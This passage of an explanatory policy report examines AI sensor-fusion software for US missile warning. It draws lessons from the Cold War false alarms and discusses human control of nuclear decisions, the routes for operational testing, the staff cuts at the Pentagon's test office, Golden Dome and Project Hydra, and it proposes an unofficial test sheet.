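The check clearly worked in 1979 and 1980, but in both cases the computers were at fault, not the sensors. A direct line from a single satellite would probably have been enough to raise doubts. Most importantly, some of the data reached the command posts without passing through the faulty equipment.

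Of the four alarms, only the one in 1983 needed a physically different sensor, and waiting for that sensor would have used up about half of the available warning time. The second satellite offered a faster check. It also used infrared, so it was not a second kind of sensor by the usual definition, but sunlight could not cause a false reading on both satellites at once. Two sensors are useful as a check if the same thing is unlikely to cause a false reading on both, whether or not they work in the same way.

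### How fusion could change the check

Software could make this comparison much faster than people did. In 1980, even software without AI could have flagged within seconds that a message reported 200 missiles while the satellites reported none.

It would need to interpret a sensor's silence correctly, however. Suppose a radar has a probability d of having detected a real attack by now, and a probability f of raising a false alarm if there is no attack. If the radar reports nothing, the odds of an attack should be multiplied by

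(1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose, with invented figures for Petrov's situation, that f is 1%. Five minutes after launch, d is zero because the missiles are still below the horizon, so the factor is about 1 and the silence is almost no evidence either way. If d is 95% after 16 minutes, the factor is about 0.05, which would lower a 50% probability of attack to about 5%. Software that used the later figure too early would wrongly dismiss a real attack, but if it ignored silence altogether, it would miss the best evidence of a false alarm.

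Fusion can also make two sensors less independent. If a satellite reports a launch, the software may direct a radar to search the same area and accept fainter echoes than usual. This helps find real missiles, but it also raises the risk of false detections. If the radar normally reports a false object in one of every 10,000 searches, and in one of every 100 at the more sensitive setting, it is 100 times as likely to confirm a launch that never happened. An operator who saw only that two sensors agreed would not know that the radar's report was weaker evidence than usual.

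The greatest risk is that a fused picture replaces the separate ones. SAC officers could reject the false missiles in 1980 because they had one display from NORAD and another from the sensors. If they had seen only one display, and the chip had corrupted it after the data were combined, nothing on the screen would have contradicted the error. DIU's provenance requirement would help, but a provenance record produced by the same software could contain the same fault. It would be safer to send the crew at least one sensor feed by a separate route, as SAC's revised procedure did.

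### The argument over AI in nuclear warning

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to reduce false alarms and give leaders more time. The 1995 alarm is probably their best example. Software that read diplomatic messages as well as radar data might have matched the rocket to Norway's announcement almost at once. But someone at the defence ministry would still have had to enter the announcement, which is roughly where the human system failed. The software would also have needed a way to guard against an enemy that announced a research launch and fired a missile instead.

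The 1983 case is less encouraging. An AI model trained on enough examples of sunlit clouds could learn to reject them, and Forden and colleagues note that Russia built up a valuable record of such natural events over the next 15 years. But the satellites had only recently entered service at the time of the alarm, and the error required an unusual alignment near the equinox, so a model would have had few examples to learn from, if any. AI might have prevented a second alarm of this kind more easily than the first.

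Faster processing would not have saved much time in 1980 either. Three minutes after the alarm began, NORAD reported that its sensors showed no launch, but the conference did not end until 29 minutes later. People spent that time on procedures, repeated checks and calls to more senior officers. Podvig found no reasonable explanation for why they did not stop sooner. Even if an AI system had given the right answer in two seconds, they might have gone through the same steps.

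Critics worry that AI would make errors harder to recognise. Podvig asks what would have happened if the officers had seen an assessment from a sophisticated algorithm instead of random numbers. They could have called NORAD, but that would not have helped if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion. The false data in 1980 were easy to doubt because they showed missiles that vanished or had already landed. A modern system might show a false attack with plausible launch sites, flight paths and targets, and display the same picture at every command post. People also tend to trust automation, which would make the error even harder to catch.

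Faults in older technology could be hard to explain too. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. But officers didn't have to understand the fault to reject the warning, because they could compare the warning with other information. They could reject a false warning from AI in the same way, provided they still had other information to compare it with.

The four cases are less informative about deliberate deception, since no enemy caused any of them. To imitate an attack, an enemy would have to produce both convincing heat signals and matching radar tracks, or interfere with the software that combines them. Interfering with the software might be easier. Hart and Goldwater raised a related concern in 1980, when they asked whether command posts could handle a real attack after false data had confused everyone.

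Another objection is that faster warnings create pressure for faster decisions. In 1979 Brzezinski believed that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski waited for confirmation, and the correction arrived just in time. If software had alerted Carter as soon as the missiles appeared on the screen, he would have had more time to decide but worse information. Saving two minutes on data processing helps only if officials use that time to check the warning. Stanford's Scott Sagan has argued that the false alarms of that period might have ended differently during serious political tension or Soviet missile tests. Because every alarm in this record ended without a launch, it is impossible to tell from the record how often luck prevented one.

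Rivals may also fear better tracking. A country's nuclear deterrent depends on some of its weapons surviving a first strike, often because they are on submarines or mobile launchers that are hard to find. If American software could combine enough data to find them, that country might disperse its weapons, put them on higher alert or hand more launch decisions to machines. None of the four alarms is direct evidence of this, but the Soviet Union did something similar in the 1980s. Afraid that an American strike would kill its leaders, it built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that a few officers in a bunker could use to send launch orders if contact with the leadership was lost.

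False alarms can also worry the other side. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter of "a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert, which could set off a chain reaction. An official who declined to be named would not rule it out.

### Human control of nuclear decisions

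US policy keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Congress then added a statement of policy to the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision.

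At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries' leaders had never said so together before. The understanding is not a treaty, and it does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance.

Some of these commitments are easier to change than others. A new administration can replace a posture review without Congress, but it cannot repeal a law. The rewrite of Directive 3000.09 would not by itself change the 2025 act.

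The Lima understanding concerns the final decision, so software that prepared the warning could be fully automatic without breaching it. Podvig considers such a rule inadequate because leaders base their decisions on information that computers have already processed. The 2022 review went further by including actions that inform the president. If the Pentagon applied that standard and used the Synthesis Engine for nuclear warning, a person would have to check its critical alerts before they reached the president, so those alerts could not go through the fully automated workflow in DIU's request.

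## Who would test the software, and which systems would act on its alerts?

A fault like the one in NORAD's message equipment does less harm if testers find it before a warning crew encounters it. Testers would get their first chance to find such faults in the Synthesis Engine at the unclassified demonstration that DIU expects from bidders.

### What a demonstration without secret data can show

Evaluators can measure speed without secret data by feeding in any suitable data at 5 gigabytes a minute and timing the results. The test needs to run long enough, though. In the earlier example, a 5-second delay took 45 seconds of a burst to build up, so a 30-second demonstration would miss the problem. Evaluators could also cut off a sensor or send the same report twice, then check what happened to the tracks and confidence scores.

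Accuracy is easier to test for satellites than for missiles. Some satellite operators publish details of their manoeuvres, so evaluators could give the software commercial telescope data and compare its answers with the operators' records. Civilian rocket launches also have known times and places, but they involve no decoys or concealment. Public data would not show whether the software can recognise a particular Russian or Chinese missile, or whether it gives a classified report the right weight.

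The solicitation does not specify who would provide the test data. A company that brings its own recordings can choose easy ones, or may already have trained its model on them. DIU could avoid both problems by giving all the companies the same recordings, ones that none of them has seen.

### The offices that could test it

DIU and the military unit that wants the software would judge the prototype against the measures in their agreement with the company. They would know the problem well but would not be independent. DIU aims to prototype commercial technology and move it into military use within 12 to 24 months, according to its *Accelerating Commercial Technology for National Security* (2025), and a failed test would make that harder.

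The armed services' operational testers carry out independent testing. Developmental testing checks whether a product meets its specifications, while operational testing checks whether ordinary crews can do their jobs with it in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which contains the main rules, requires trained operators, realistic threats and the other systems the product has to work with. The supplier's staff may take part only in jobs they would also do in real operations. If the Space Force turned out to be the user, the Department of the Air Force's *Test and Evaluation* would also apply.

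Another office, the Joint Interoperability Test Command, checks whether military systems can exchange data. A programme that shares data outside its own service or agency needs the command's certificate before it fields a new capability or an upgrade. The Synthesis Engine would probably need one, since DIU wants it to draw on data from many sources.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the Pentagon's most important tests. For each programme on its oversight list, it approves the test plan, does its own analysis of the results and reports to Congress.

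Testers also have a Department of Defense manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *DoDM 5000.101* (2024). But *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, says that the tools for assessing AI are still emerging and that comprehensive testing is difficult for many AI systems.

### Would a DIU prototype have to pass an operational test?

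The software would not automatically undergo an operational test. The Pentagon can award a production contract after a successful prototype, and the law does not require an operational test for the prototype to count as successful. Later testing depends on how the Pentagon brings the software into use.

| Route into use | Operational testing required |
|---|---|
| DIU prototype agreement alone | None by law; the agreement sets its own measures |
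| Urgent need, fielded in under two years | Enough to inform the decision to deploy, with another assessment afterwards |
| Rapid prototyping or fielding (the "middle tier") | A demonstration, run like a full test if the product goes straight into long-term use |
| Software pathway | Full initial test to support the decision to field |
| Element of the ballistic missile defence system | Full initial test before large-scale production |

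The United States Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets the requirement for missile defence, and computer simulation alone does not satisfy it. The same law covers the largest weapons programmes, but a DIU software project is unlikely to cost enough to count as one. The Pentagon's own instruction sets the rules for the other three acquisition routes. For middle-tier programmes, users and an independent test agency choose the test conditions together, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*.

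The missile defence rule fits software poorly. It stops a system from going beyond "low-rate initial production" until the test is complete, which makes sense for interceptors built in batches. Engineers could quickly copy the Synthesis Engine to every command post, so it is unclear when the test would be due. If the software only sent alerts to the missile defence system, without formally becoming part of it, the rule might not apply at all.

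DOT&E could still put the project on its oversight list. It may add programmes, including prototypes, that attract strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon or provide a critical combat capability. Missile warning software could easily qualify, but DOT&E has had to become more selective.

### Cuts at the test office

In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that 106 of the 126 posts had been filled. Hegseth's memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractor support within seven days, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. His reason, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of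 Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), was that the office did redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

The office had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's team for space and strategic weapons fell from 14 posts to 3, then rose to 9. That team would be the obvious one to oversee the Synthesis Engine.

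The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. Authorised civilian posts fell by a larger share, so the number of programmes per post rose from about two to nearly four. Staff told GAO they had been assigned programmes in fields they did not know well.

The Pentagon's fastest purchasing programmes receive the least oversight. In February 2026, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), even though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Its staff warned that the services could use rapid buying routes to avoid legally required tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether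 to put middle-tier programmes explicitly under the office's authority. A DIU prototype that had not yet entered one of these routes would be even easier to overlook.

GAO found a greater risk that weapons with undocumented faults would reach troops, but did not identify any that had. It also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's processes.

### The rules in late 2026

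The testing instruction dates from December 2024, and DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still listed it alongside entries from April 2026. But the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, includes testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate when they hinder rapid fielding. Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

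The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth described barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks" in a speech covered by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The board cannot waive the test for elements of the missile defence system, because Congress required it by law. An instruction requires the software pathway's test, so the board could apparently waive that test for the Synthesis Engine.

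Under the strategy, the Pentagon wants to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. If the Synthesis Engine used a commercial language model to read intelligence reports, each new version of the model could change the engine's answers and make earlier test results out of date. The strategy also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services by early July 2026. A supplier that agreed to such a term could probably not forbid the Pentagon from connecting its software to weapons, even if it had built the software only to warn crews.

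The status of the Pentagon's older guidance on AI ethics is less clear. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI, that it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In its own 2021 guidelines, DIU asked project teams to choose performance measures and a baseline in advance. Neither document had been publicly withdrawn by early December 2026. However, the January strategy rejects "utopian idealism" in its section on responsible AI and orders the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

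DIU's solicitation mentions neither set of guidance, but some of the same ideas appear in its technical requirements. The required provenance records and documented training data would make the software more traceable. The solicitation follows the advice about a baseline less closely, because DIU does not name one.

Recent defence acts do little to fill these gaps. The fiscal 2026 act's section on waiver notifications concerns Directive 3000.09, so it would matter only if the directive covered the software. In a statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, Congress gave the test office, DOT&E, 60 days to report how the cuts had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May, according to Military Times.

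### A possible test sheet

The following test sheet is an unofficial proposal based on what DIU left out of its request. The pass marks are only examples, and the right ones would depend on what happens after an alert.

| Measure | Test | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | Replay 30 days of recorded data that contain no attack | 20 or fewer in total |
| Missed threats | Add 93 realistic threats to recorded data at times unknown to the company | At most one missed |
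| Calibration | Check 400 identifications with scores of about 90% | 87% to 93% correct |
| Lost sensor | Repeat the tests with each main sensor switched off in turn | Scores still calibrated, and the display names the missing sensor |
| Unfamiliar objects | Remove one weapon type at a time from the threat library and training data | At least nine in ten reported as unknown |

If false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate, 20 or fewer in 30 days would give 95% confidence that the long-run average is below one a day. Missing only one of 93 test threats would give the same confidence that the software detects at least 95% of similar threats. The calibration range allows for chance, because software that is right 90% of the time when it gives a 90% score would usually get between 87% and 93% of 400 such cases right.

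Testers should use the same software version and settings in every test. Otherwise a company could set its software to require strong evidence for an alert in the false-alarm test and weak evidence in the test for missed threats. The software would then pass both tests even if it could not avoid false alarms and catch threats at the same time.

The test with a lost sensor would show whether the software lowers its scores accordingly when it has less evidence. In the earlier base-rate example, losing one of two independent sensors would reduce the share of correct alerts from 91% to 9%. If the software still scored them at 91%, the crew would trust them far too much.

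Real missile launches would be best for the calibration test, but they are scarce. Even at the 2016 rate of nearly 180 flight tests a year, collecting 400 would take more than two years, and not all of them would get a score near 90%. Testers could add space launches and satellite manoeuvres, and report each kind of event separately so that good results for satellites did not hide poor results for missiles.

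Repeating the false-alarm test after every update need not take long. Thirty days of data at 25 megabytes a minute come to about 1,080 gigabytes. Software that could handle DIU's burst rate could process that in 3.6 hours if it used the timestamps in the recordings instead of the computer's clock. Tests with real crews would take much longer, but they would not be needed after every small change.

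### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system for the US homeland, is the most obvious large user of such alerts. It would link existing and new sensors and interceptors from several services, and its command-and-control (C2) software would have to work out which interceptors could reach which missiles. The Golden Dome office has brought together nine companies to guide development of the C2 network.

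The first large tests focused on this software. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that at least one of the two tests took place in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lt. Gen. Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said the tests were meant to validate the software and new links between sensors and weapons. Gen. Michael Guetlein, its director, called the results very promising but gave few details. The office has not published error rates, so the tests do not show how often the software would identify a missile correctly.

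Both kinds of error would affect such a system. If an attack consisted of 10 warheads and 40 decoys, and the software mislabelled a tenth of each, it would label four decoys as warheads and one warhead as a decoy. A defence that fired two interceptors at each supposed warhead would waste eight on decoys and let the mislabelled warhead through. Sending the labels in two seconds instead of five would not correct either mistake.

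Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that US forces overseas could also eventually use the command-and-control software. Those forces may face shorter missile flights and have many friendly aircraft nearby, as Patriot crews did in Iraq, so a test based only on attacks on the US homeland would not be enough.

A lack of money could delay all of this. Golden Dome's projected budget is $180 billion, while independent estimates exceed $1 trillion. In August 2026, most of the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for the programme depended on Congress passing another special budget bill, and Gibson's plans for larger tests over the next year depended on funding for that year. *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reports the programme leader's appeal for help.

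### Project Hydra

Hydra, DIU's project to link the Space Force's ground systems, could bring data to the Synthesis Engine and carry its alerts to other units. Of the three companies that won awards, Snowflake will build software that lets users find and combine data without moving them from where they are stored, Minadeo reported. Anduril will supply Lattice, a network layer designed to keep working if one point fails. DRS Raft offers software that links cloud systems with units that may lose their connection.

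DIU's solicitation for Hydra sets a target of less than a second for processing delays, which is stricter than the Synthesis Engine's target. DIU is also seeking software that can carry out plans autonomously while an operator supervises. If the two projects were connected, a false alert could therefore start a plan within seconds unless someone stopped it.

A network with several routes also makes double counting more likely, so each report would have to keep its original identification number all the way through Hydra. Testers could check this by sending copies of a report by different routes, but only with both products connected.

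DIU let each company recommend which Mission Deltas to connect first, so the first ones may not include missile warning. If the schedule started in September 2026, when Snowflake received its agreement, the first two Deltas should be able to work together by September 2027.

DIU does not mention Golden Dome or Hydra in its request for the Synthesis Engine, and no public document had linked the software to either programme by early December 2026. DIU requires the software to work with existing C2 systems, so a connection would be technically plausible. But each programme may buy or build its own software for the same job.

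### Is the Pentagon buying faster than it can test?

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to DOT&E "reckless and damaging" and warned that they could expose troops to untested systems. Some of the test office's staff share this concern. They have particular reason to worry about software like the Synthesis Engine, because a false-alarm problem may not be obvious until the software has run for weeks on real data.

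Hegseth argues that delay also puts troops at risk, because they have to fight with older tools. He told an audience at the National War College in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The tool that Air Force special operations put together during the Iran war supports this argument if it saved as many aircraft as their commander believes, because a normal programme would probably have delivered it after the fighting ended.

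The cancelled GPS control system is evidence for both sides. Years of conventional development produced software that the Space Force could not use, but tests found the problems before GPS depended on it. Testing helps only if someone acts on the results. The Army took Patriot to war in 2003 even though its system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises.

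The two goals conflict less if testers join early. In a separate review, GAO made 13 recommendations for changing the Pentagon's test policies, including involving testers in planning purchases, testing in repeated steps and getting regular user feedback. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

Because the Synthesis Engine is software, testers could also run it beside the existing warning system for several months, on real classified data, with its alerts going only to them. A similar test would be difficult with a new aircraft or interceptor. Testers could begin as soon as the prototype had permission to use the data, and they could count false alarms every day without disturbing a crew. Real attacks would be too rare to measure missed threats this way, so testers would still need recorded and simulated launches. If the results were good, crews could start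 using the alerts while the slower tests for any connection to weapons continued.
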